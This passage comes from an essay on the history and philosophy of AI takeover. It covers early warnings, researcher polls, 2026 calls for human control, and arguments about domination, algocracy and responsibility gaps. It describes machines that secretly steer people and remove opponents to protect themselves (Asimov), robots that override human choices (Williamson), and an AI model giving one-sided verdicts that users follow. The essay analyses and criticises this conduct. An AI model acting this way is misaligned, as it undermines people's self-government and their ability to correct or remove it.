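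Burck had two replies. The first was that the existence of such warnings showed that people were unlikely to overlook them. By that reasoning, publishing any warning would make it unnecessary. The second was that a company that left its judgement to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. This argument is better, but it works only while the machine's judgement is worse than the manager's. Once the machine's is better, a company that keeps the manager will lose to those that use the machine.

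### Dreyfus and the failed forecasts

Dreyfus, a philosopher, thought that the research was not heading for human-level intelligence. He wrote his critique for RAND, where Armer had defended the field, and began with researchers' predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Three years later, a ten-year-old beginner beat the chess program that Simon and his colleagues had written. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus called the field's "most unequivocal failure". Across the field, he saw early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty.

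Dreyfus thought AI's difficulties had a common cause. Suppose a programmer wants a chess program to recognise when a piece is in danger. The definition of danger has to cover whether the piece has a defender, what a capture would uncover, who is ahead, and other factors. Eventually the programmer can define one of these only by asking which pieces are in danger, which makes the definition circular. A human player avoids this by making the idea of danger only as precise as the position requires. Dreyfus argued that a digital computer could not do this because it handles only separate, unambiguous pieces of information. He concluded that "the boundary is near" and compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

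Dreyfus was right that Simon's ten years were far too few and that hand-written rules handle ordinary language badly. He was wrong to blame the digital computer. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a machine that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and thought such a machine would have to be an entirely different kind of device. Neural networks work in roughly that way, and they run on digital computers. But a reader who accepted his argument in 1965 had no reason to worry about a machine takeover.

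### Good's association and the meeting at Lake Como

In 1970 Good proposed that someone start an association to consider ultraintelligent machines. Even if the chance of one arriving soon was small, he wrote, its effects would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". In a passage reprinted in Muehlhauser's timeline, he hoped that by 1980 "the implications and the safeguards will have been thoroughly discussed".

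Nothing seems to have come of Good's proposal. He had published it in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, in an article that also covered the history of computers and a scheme for "press-button peace". Probably few computer scientists saw it.

Some researchers did discuss the subject two years later. In June 1972 ten men, nearly all from machine intelligence research and related industries, met for five days at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, who had been a close friend of Good's when both were wartime codebreakers, organised the meeting. The readings included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine.

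The group's list of dangers included losing control of systems too complex to understand, the transfer of decisions from people to machines, new tools for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. Its joint conclusion, however, was that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and it did not call for action.

John McCarthy, another founder of the field, considered it "too early to speculate". He thought that human-level machines might take five hundred years or only five. He recognized that if a machine were built to make its designer press a reward button, it might be easier for the machine to control the designer than to please him, but he thought existing attempts were too primitive to be dangerous. He expected AI itself to help people understand the consequences of different policies. But if human-level machines could have been only five years away,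 leaving policy until later was risky.

Powell argues that the claim that it was too early was disingenuous and partly motivated by money. Michie first planned to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", and described it to its funders entirely in terms of threats. By the time it took place, "implications" had replaced "responsibility" and the agenda also listed benefits. Meanwhile, the mathematician James Lighthill was writing a report for the British government that criticised Michie's research and recommended moving money away from building robots. The timing gives Powell's argument some support, but it does not show that the participants were insincere. Michie had the most to lose, yet he was the one who kept pursuing the subject. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, then tried to hold a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not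 find enough money or participants.

In 2009, the main American society for AI research convened a panel on the long-term future, which was closer to Good's association than earlier efforts had been. The panel reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and, as Yampolskiy (2021) reports in *AI Risk Skepticism*, was sceptical of both that idea and any "large-scale loss of control".

### What researchers say in polls

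In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) published a poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible. Most of the others chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

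The poll was small, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes how little anyone knows about its methods. Michie did not report how many people skipped the takeover question, and "substantial" is vague. Still, the result shows that not everyone who understood computers at the time thought the idea was absurd. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other poll about human-level AI from the next three decades.

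Two much larger surveys have since given results that look contradictory. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers an open-ended question in what they believe is the largest survey so far, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026).

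| Survey | Researchers | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Risk of an ultimate "takeover" by intelligent machines | About half negligible, most of the rest substantial |
| AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2023 | 2,778 in all; 1,321 for this wording | Probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 in all; 3,718 for this question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Malicious use 10.6%, misinformation 8.8%, jobs 7.1%, alignment and control 4%, existential risk 3% |

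The answers are compatible. People answer an open question with what is already on their minds, whereas a request for a probability makes them consider one particular outcome. A householder may worry more about burglary than fire and still think the house has a 5% chance of burning down.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts agrees that the numbers are not reliable forecasts, but argues that they are still useful because they show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, which people had often denied.

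The result is unlikely to have come from a committed minority of worried researchers who were keener to take part. The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. But half of that group gave at least 5% to something they had barely considered, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

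Most of the people invited to take either survey did not respond. The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for theirs, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts that rate at 4%, counting only the 4,260 people whose answers the researchers analysed, out of 99,516 invited.

Estimates can depend a great deal on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a similar question, and the average answer was about 50%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models, and almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause. Because these models learn from human writing, their answers reflect, at best indirectly, the views of the people who wrote it.

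Even a perfect sample would show only what researchers believe. Yampolskiy points out that building AI systems does not make someone an expert on controlling them, just as a specialist in cement is not automatically an expert on emergency exits.

### Why so little happened

Failed forecasts cannot fully explain the neglect, though they are the usual explanation. Simon's predictions and Good's missed dates surely made the whole subject look foolish, but most researchers had not made such forecasts. Respondents to Michie's poll divided roughly equally between expecting human-level machines in about twenty years, in about fifty, and later still. Grace found in 2015 that it was still too early for nearly three-quarters of their predictions to have failed. Failed forecasts also cannot explain why so few people responded in 1964, when Simon's predictions still had three years to run.

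The need for research money better explains how researchers, at least, responded. According to Yampolskiy, a paper on deliberately malicious AI drew messages from some senior researchers who worried that it might hurt funding. Such worries give scientists a good reason to keep quiet, but they don't explain why governments, which supplied much of the money, didn't ask about the warnings.

The association with fiction probably put off both researchers and governments. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) polled experts on when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and the median respondent expected an even chance of it by 2040–2050. Müller and Bostrom wrote there that some people still ignored the risks or considered them science fiction. Wilks, an AI researcher, complained in 2019 that Bostrom's warnings were science fiction, and advised readers of frightening articles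 to ask first whether the author had any hands-on experience of the technology. That is a sensible question, but people also dismissed the warning from Turing, who had designed and programmed computers.

The best reason for doing nothing was that ultraintelligent machines seemed remote. In 1965 nobody knew how one would work, so nobody could have written useful rules for it. Rules designed for the programs of the time would have fitted neural networks badly. This justifies the lack of regulation, but it is a poor excuse for the lack of study, which was all that Good had asked for and would have cost very little. Safeguards may also take longer to develop than the machine. If they take thirty years, people can safely wait twenty years to start only if they know the machine is at least fifty years away.

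### Laboratories and governments

By 2023, people building the machines had begun to give the warnings themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some of these warnings. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

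It was now much harder to dismiss the idea of machines taking control as a fantasy of outsiders. But the warnings came from companies that were racing to build such machines, so listeners could reasonably wonder whether the companies were admitting a danger or promoting their products.

In late 2026, heads of government and the United Nations took up the question of control directly:

- **23 November.** António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing the risks of AI within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Good had allowed ten years just for discussion.
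- **30 November.** The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Presidents Trump and Xi had also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke reported that China referred to keeping AI "always under human control" in its account of the talks, while Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

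People easily agree that humans should keep control, because almost nobody wants machines to have it, but agreement becomes difficult when a government would have to give up an advantage, as in the rivalry between nations that Cade described in 1966.

### Whether the question is a distraction

Some critics think this attention is misplaced. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that a few powerful voices dominate the debate, and that AI safety research has put speculative dangers ahead of harms that are more immediate and affect people unequally. They want researchers and policymakers to work on the risks that already concern the public. In their survey, researchers and the British public picked the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Powell similarly criticizes the Lake Como group, arguing that its interest in machines with human-level ability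 led it to neglect the harms that might occur on the way to building them.

The objection has some force, since officials have limited time and a company may prefer discussing extinction to discussing copyright. But it depends on attention to one danger reducing attention to the others, which the survey did not measure. Many precautions also address more than one danger. In his article, Michie recommended auditing computer programs because he feared that city dwellers would come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. Such an audit could also uncover a biased lending program.

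When efforts to prevent takeover compete for money with efforts to prevent fraud and disinformation, the split should depend on how likely and how bad each danger is, and on how much the money would help. The number of researchers who name each danger first is a poor guide. Takeover is much less certain than fraud or disinformation, which are already happening. But people can repair much of the damage from fraud, and they might not be able to recover after losing control.

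## What human autonomy would lose under machine rule

Suppose machines were in charge and kept everyone healthy, safe and comfortable, much as Butler imagined when he compared people under machine rule to horses and dogs. Most people would still feel they had lost something, and would probably call it autonomy or freedom. Those words cover at least three things, and a person can lose any one of them while keeping the other two.

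Personal autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own reasons. A woman who chooses her job, husband and holidays by horoscope has given up much of it. But she can stop following the horoscope at any time, so it has no power over her, and she can still vote in a country that governs itself.

Collective self-government is a community's power to make and revise the decisions that bind it. Suppose a town's long-dead founder wrote its laws into a deed that nobody can amend. The laws are few and mild, so people live much as they please. Judges must apply them to the letter, and the townspeople can dismiss any judge who doesn't, so no living person can impose their will on anyone else. But if the deed forbids a bridge, the town can't build one, even if everybody wants it.

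Domination is being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other uses it. A man who votes and makes his own choices is still dominated if his employer owns his house and could sack and evict him on a whim. Even if the employer likes him and leaves him alone, his job and home depend on the employer's continuing to like him.

### Robots that guard people from harm

In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947), people lose all three. Underhill sells household robots in a small town, where a rival firm opens, staffed entirely by humanoid robots that must guard people from harm. One of them asks him to sign over his property in exchange for their service. When he refuses, it tells him sweetly, "You have no choice, really."

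The humanoids hardly need force. They offer every household a free trial and expect most people to be glad to sign afterward. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid says he no longer has to work, and the bank stops lending to Underhill's business because it has such a solid competitor. After Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid explains that driving is too dangerous for people, and that nobody will need police once every person is "completely supervised".

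The most obvious loss is personal autonomy. In *The Humanoids*, as Kirkus Reviews summarizes it, the robots forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new. A mountaineer knows that she may fall and thinks the climb is worth it, but under a rule against harm her opinion doesn't count. Seat-belt laws also override people's judgement, but they cover a single choice, and voters can repeal them.

Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing Williamson's robots with Asimov's, describes how Williamson's humanoids perform brain surgery on people who resist. The surgery removes both the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled, so the patient no longer complains. Contentment is therefore poor evidence that people still govern their own lives, since a ruler can make people content by changing what they want.

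People also lose self-government, because no election could repeal the robots' directive. They are at the mercy of the humanoids' judgement, because the humanoids alone decide what counts as harm and nobody can dismiss them. This domination is less obvious than the employer's, because the humanoids are incapable of crime and have no whims. In that respect they seem more like the judges in the town, but the townspeople can dismiss a judge who departs from the deed.

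### Machines that steer in secret

Asimov (1950) described a gentler kind of rule in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. Machines plan the world's economy by telling managers what to do, but small things have begun to go wrong, such as a steel company producing too much and a canal falling two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the world's Co-ordinator, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying the Machines on purpose, and he plans to outlaw the society.

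Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, says that nobody can disobey the Machines. They learn how far each manager tends to depart from their instructions and allow for it. If the right output is 900 tons, and a manager always makes 10% less than he is told to, the Machine tells him to make 1,000.

Calvin guesses that the errors are deliberate. The Machines must not let humanity come to harm, and they calculate that their own destruction would harm it. So they gently remove their opponents from positions of influence. One man loses his factory and gets another job, where he can do no damage. The Machines explain none of this, because the truth might hurt people's pride. They may be taking humanity towards bigger cities or back to farming, and "only the Machines know" which.

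Personal autonomy survives fairly well in this world. Most people go on choosing their work and their friends, and nobody operates on their brains. The manager who makes 900 tons is worse off, because he thinks he is defying the Machine while it uses his defiance to get the output it had planned. The main loss is of self-government, and the secrecy makes it complete. Underhill at least knows who controls him, whereas a community in this world can't revise a decision because it doesn't know that anyone has made one.

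Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. "It never had any, really," Calvin answers, because mankind was always at the mercy of the climate, war and economic forces that it did not understand. She has a point, since a drought can leave a farmer with fewer choices than a kindly Machine would. But people have had some say. They learned what caused floods and smallpox and did something about them, whereas the Machines would anticipate any attempt to change course.

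A drought does not dominate anyone either, because it has no will to please or offend. People once tried to appease the weather, but only because they thought someone controlled it.

### Sparrow's argument against friendly machines

Much research on the dangers of AI aims to make a superintelligence "friendly", so that it would look after people's interests. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks success would still be a disaster. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) begins with a remark attributed to Marvin Minsky in 1970, that if we are lucky, the computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow replies that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind.

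He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see those interests. A tax law is interference, but it need not be arbitrary if citizens can challenge it and throw out the government that passed it. Sparrow's argument then goes roughly like this:

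1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and they cannot effectively contest or check what it does.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, and people could not check it.
4. Making it friendly would change what it wants to do with this power, but would not take the power away.
5. Therefore, even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and they would not be free.

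He concludes that if AI research might really produce a superintelligence, people have strong reason to halt it.

A master can control a slave without ever interfering with him. The slave will probably do what he thinks the master wants anyway, because he expects the master to step in if he doesn't. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses this case to answer the many people who would reject the first premise because they think a person is free as long as nobody actually stops her from doing what she wants.

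Sparrow expects people to fawn on a superintelligence as dogs fawn on their owners. He also applies Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. The test can give the wrong result because it depends on what people feel. After the brain surgery in Williamson's story, for example, a patient could presumably look happily into a humanoid's eyes and so pass the test.

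### Machines that people choose, can remove, or that want nothing

A fair vote to put a machine in charge would make little difference to Sparrow's argument if people could not take the power back. A country that elects a president for life with unlimited powers is as much at his mercy as if he had seized power, and people born later never had a vote. A limited grant of power is different. When Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until they had sailed past the Sirens, he set both the purpose of their power over him and when it would end.

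Sparrow's argument depends on a premise he takes from earlier writers, that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power. He calls citizens' capacity to overthrow a government the "ultimate check" on it, so by his own standard the argument would fail if people could remove the machine. Someone who expects people to keep control can therefore agree with everything he says about freedom and still reject his conclusion.

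The power to remove the machine must be real, and it hardly is if hospitals would stop working without the machine. Everyone must also share that power. If 51% of voters can dismiss the machine, it needs to please only them, and the other 49% are at its mercy. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that Pettit requires citizens to have "equally shared control" over those in power, which is hard to achieve when the ruler is far more capable than they are.

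A machine that would never want to harm people is a harder case. Sparrow thinks it would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the machine's design made it incapable of wanting to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could build such a machine or that it would count as an agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that decent people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody doubts that they are agents. If Luck is right, a machine could in principle be both intelligent and harmless in the way Sparrow requires, though nobody knows how to make one.

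A system with no desires, such as a program that sets taxes by a fixed formula, doesn't dominate anybody, although the people who control it might. It can still take away self-government, as the founder's deed does.

### Rule by algorithm

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, worries about systems of this ordinary kind. "Algocracy" is his word for government in which computer programs organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can act on it. It doesn't require machines to seize power or to have interests of their own. His argument is short:

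1. Legitimate public decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Therefore, that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an example. People used to shelve books with books and kitchenware with kitchenware, so anyone could find things. Amazon's program puts each item wherever there is space and records its barcode. This wastes less space, and everyone understands the purpose, but no worker can find anything without the program. Danaher fears that governments will adopt one useful system after another until citizens are in the same position as the workers.

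Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that it does so. That is a demanding standard, and even before computers few citizens could have said how tax inspectors chose their targets. Danaher accepts that people already rely on experts to decide for them, but he regards this as a compromise they should try to improve on.

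He also considers several remedies, including the right under European law not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. But a human reviewer can't do much with a system that nobody understands, and if only a few specialists understand it, citizens are ruled by those specialists instead of by algorithms.

Another remedy is to give everyone a personal AI that explains the others. Danaher doubts this would work, based on evidence from chess. At the time, teams of humans and computers played better than either alone, but strong human players could be a handicap because they kept second-guessing the computer. If the best way to use an AI partner is to defer to it, having one does little to keep people involved.

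Danaher does not recommend removing the systems. Programs can find tax evaders that an understaffed agency would miss, and the recovered tax pays for public services. Carefully designed programs may also be less biased than officials. He thinks people would give up some control and understanding in exchange for real benefits, which raises the question of how much those benefits are worth.

### Whether good government would be enough

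Luck agrees with Sparrow that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but he doesn't think this has to be so bad. He points out that God would dominate people too, since nobody could overthrow him. Anyone who hopes there is a good God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck would reject the assumption that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which pampered, frightened humans set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them, and argues that it would be better to have an AI that could stop them against their will.

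A firm believer in Pettit's kind of freedom could accept the conclusion about God. God is also good by definition, whereas people would have to guess whether the machine was good. The story about the aliens shows that it can be right to stop people from harming others, which the police already do, but it doesn't support ruling people for their own good.

Luck's comparison with parents is a closer match. Parents dominate their children, and he thinks they should, because children could not otherwise get proper care. But children grow up, and Luck admits that adults are not vulnerable in the same way.

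The two philosophers disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Luck accepts that people would lose some freedom, and Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Their disagreement is over how much benefit good government would have to offer in return.

Political philosophers have long argued about whether those who know most should rule. According to *Cognitive Comparability*, Jason Brennan thinks voters' incompetence justifies restricting political participation, and a superintelligent ruler would be the extreme version of this idea. Robert Dahl replied to such proposals that no group has ever had the knowledge and virtue they require. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, but its virtue would be hard to check, and a mistake about it could be permanent.

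People would not necessarily be worse off under a ruler they could never remove. Suppose that three elected governments in ten are bad and that voters always replace them at the next election, so that a country has about thirty bad years a century. If a machine that nobody can remove has a 5% chance of being a bad ruler forever, the average is five bad years a century. People would then do better under elected governments only if a year under the bad machine was more than six times as bad as a year under a bad elected government. It easily could be, since the machine, unlike elected politicians, would not have to win another election. But the 5% is invented, and nobody would know the true figure before handing over power.

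The comparison also measures only how well people are governed. Someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves, even rather badly, will rate machine rule lower from the start.

Another reply to Sparrow is that people already defer to experts routinely and without harm. Few passengers, for example, understand how the pilot lands the plane. But passengers leave only the flying to the pilot and still choose the destination themselves. Human experts also check one another. If one machine were better than every human at everything, no second opinion would be worth having, except perhaps one from another machine.

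Machines can also enlarge people's choices, for example by curing diseases or giving everyone a good lawyer. A rich pet might have far more choices than a poor citizen. Pettit would compare the pet to a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes, since the horse has plenty of options only for as long as the rider allows. Someone who is hungry or ill may sensibly care more about having options than about how secure those options are. But a machine doesn't need to be in charge to cure diseases, so these added choices are a better reason to build useful machines than to let them rule.

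### Asking a machine to solve ethics

In 1982, I. J. Good considered handing even moral judgement over to a machine, in a passage that Muehlhauser's timeline reprints. He wrote that the problems of philosophy were "nowhere near solution" after 2,500 years, so it might be a mistake to wait for the answers before designing an ethical machine. The alternative he considered was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve those problems.

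Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, similarly wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". That condition matters because greater intelligence may not be enough to answer a question that depends partly on what people care about.

Good's plan requires people to build the machine before they know what an ethical machine would be like. The machine would not have to be ethical in every respect, as long as it answered honestly and then waited while people thought about the answer. But this is close to the docility he had hoped for in 1965, and it would be no easier to ensure.

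People would also have trouble checking the machine's answers to moral questions. If it told them that eating meat was a grave wrong and gave reasons they could follow, they could learn from it without losing any autonomy. If it told them that torturing people for fun was harmless, they would conclude that it was broken. In both cases they would be testing the answer against what they already believed. They would therefore be least likely to trust the answers they disagreed with most, even though they would need those answers most if the machine was right.

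Suppose, though, that people had excellent evidence that the machine was reliable, but its reasoning was too long for anyone to follow. A woman asks it whether to move her ailing father into a nursing home, and it correctly tells her she should. She can accept the answer without losing her autonomy, just as she can take a medicine without understanding the chemistry. She has her own reason to accept it, because the machine is usually right, and she is free to ignore the advice.

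But she can't explain the decision to her father, and she won't know whether it still holds if his health improves. If she makes all her moral decisions this way, her only reason for them will be that the machine is usually right, and she will be living like the woman with the horoscope, though with a more reliable guide.

Her following an answer she doesn't understand is also different from a government imposing it on everybody. Danaher draws on a tradition in political philosophy which holds that people who have to obey a rule should be able to understand the reasons for it. On that view, a law based only on the machine's answer would take away some of a community's self-government, even if the law was excellent.

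Yudkowsky proposed basing the machine's answers on people's own values. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, the machine would work out what humanity would choose if "we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Someone who takes a drunk friend's car keys reasons in much the same way. The friend usually agrees the next morning, but humanity might never become wise enough to judge whether it agreed with the machine. People would live by the choices of wiser selves who did not exist, and would have to trust the machine's account of what those selves would choose.

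### What people already hand over

People now voluntarily ask AI systems for moral advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude over about a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs and ones in which users left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

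Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate and severe cases of any kind together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software. Users asked whether they were in the wrong, or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude sometimes gave a firm verdict on someone after hearing only one side. Users seldom argued with the verdict. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me".

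The researchers measured the potential for harm, and they stress that deferring to someone is not always a loss of power. Signs that users had actually acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a moral judgement that conflicted with their own values. But they could have detected one only if the user had said so in the same conversation, and people who have taken on someone else's values may never notice.

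Shaw and Nave tested how carefully people check what an AI tells them. Participants solved reasoning puzzles designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer, and some could consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, those who opened the chat followed its advice more than 90% of the time when it was right and about 80% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone got about 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when its advice was right and 31% when it was wrong, and having it made them more confident in both cases.

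Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answers uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself. Participants scored higher by deferring to the chatbot, but they were bad at noticing when they shouldn't. If people trusted the chatbot equally whatever its record, it would have to be wrong more than about 62% of the time before they did better without it. The puzzles had known answers, so participants could at least find out afterwards that they had been wrong, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband has no answer to check against.

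People also seem to like handing over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues found that, among the conversations Claude's users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. They suggest this may reflect a lasting human desire to defer. A company that rewards its models for pleasing users in the short term could therefore be teaching them to make more of people's decisions.

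## Who is responsible for what such machines do

When something goes badly wrong, people want to know who should answer for it. Philosophers generally hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if two conditions are met:

1. **Control.** The person could have acted differently, and the outcome depended on what they did.
2. **Knowledge.** The person knew what they were doing, or should have known.

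A driver whose brakes fail without warning cannot control the crash, and a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle does not know it is the wrong drug. Neither is to blame, unless the driver had skipped repairs or the nurse had reason to doubt the label.

A learning machine makes both conditions harder to meet. Its behaviour depends partly on experiences that its designer did not choose, so the designer may not know what it will do. It may also act too fast for its user to stop it. But people still chose to build it and switch it on.

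### Hiding behind a machine

Arthur Samuel thought that a machine's intentions all come from people, which implies that the programmer, or whoever gives the orders, is always responsible for what the machine does. This view works well for ordinary mistakes. When a programming error destroyed 117 weather balloons at once in 1971, whoever wrote or approved the faulty program was responsible. The view works less well for a program like Samuel's own, which made moves he could not have predicted.

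Wiener worried more about people who wanted a machine to take the blame. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he described "gadget worshipers", who love machines partly because machines let them avoid responsibility for dangerous decisions. He thought people had always looked for such excuses. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first. A firing squad gets a few blank cartridges, so each man can hope his shot was harmless. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, said he had followed orders. Wiener expected the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war to soothe his conscience in the same way.

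The blank cartridges change how the soldiers feel but not what they agreed to do. Similarly, an official who leaves a decision to a machine has still chosen to do so. Wiener thought that automation would increase planners' responsibility because it would let them do things "which they would not have thought of doing before" (quoted in Bynum).

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that officials were already using computers to avoid responsibility. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) described the huge programs that the American military used to select targets in Vietnam and to play war games. Teams of programmers had patched them together over many years, and most of the programmers had left by the time anyone used them. Nobody understood these programs well enough to change them safely, and too many people depended on them to give them up.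 Weizenbaum concluded that responsibility had "altogether evaporated". When his father ended an argument by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree, which people cannot do with a program that nobody understands.

Weizenbaum's claim that responsibility had "evaporated" is too strong. He also accused policymakers of abdicating their responsibility, and people are responsible for abdicating. But no one could explain the decisions any longer, which is a serious loss in itself.

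In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that people should not give some tasks to computers. His examples included legal cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning, according to the University of St Andrews lecture notes *What computers shouldn’t do*. John McCarthy, in a hostile review, read him as claiming that computers could never reason as well as people. Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out in *A Response to John McCarthy* that the book set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He expected its intelligence to remain alien to some human concerns because it would not have learned about the world as a human does.

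McCarthy saw no objection to a machine psychotherapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that he feared patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. Evidence could show that this prediction about patients is wrong. His position is stronger for courts. A convicted man can reasonably demand reasons from a person who has to defend them, however accurate the machine is. But if judges reach the wrong verdict in 4% of cases and the machine in 2%, keeping the judges means 20 more wrong verdicts in every thousand trials.

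### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the problem its usual name in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the way people divide responsibility for ordinary products. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The user learns from instructions, written or implied, what the product will do, and so takes over control of it from the manufacturer.

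Matthias thought that learning machines upset this arrangement:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it.
2. A machine that keeps learning while people use it changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. Often nobody can supervise it, because it has more information than its operator or works too fast.
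4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for a growing class of things that machines do.

He added that people would not give these machines up, because simpler ones could not do the same work. In one of his examples, sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building learn where to wait by trial and error. They strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. A machine that learns this way has to make some mistakes, so this one is not evidence of bad design. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child.

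The second premise is true of particular actions but much less so of the overall risk. Suppose a company sells 10,000 robot dogs, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a child in a given year. The company should expect about ten injuries a year, though it cannot say which children will be hurt. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they cannot rule out an error by a particular machine. But a person can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing who will suffer from it. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the lifts' manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise their dangers.

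This leaves a smaller gap, the harm that still occurs when a machine is worth using and everyone has taken reasonable care. People usually call such harm an accident. Matthias himself said that nobody is to blame if a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. The word "accident" is much harder to accept when a machine has refused someone a loan or chosen someone as a target, because these look like decisions.

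### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sixteen years before he argued against friendly superintelligence, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an airborne weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. His argument is:

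1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
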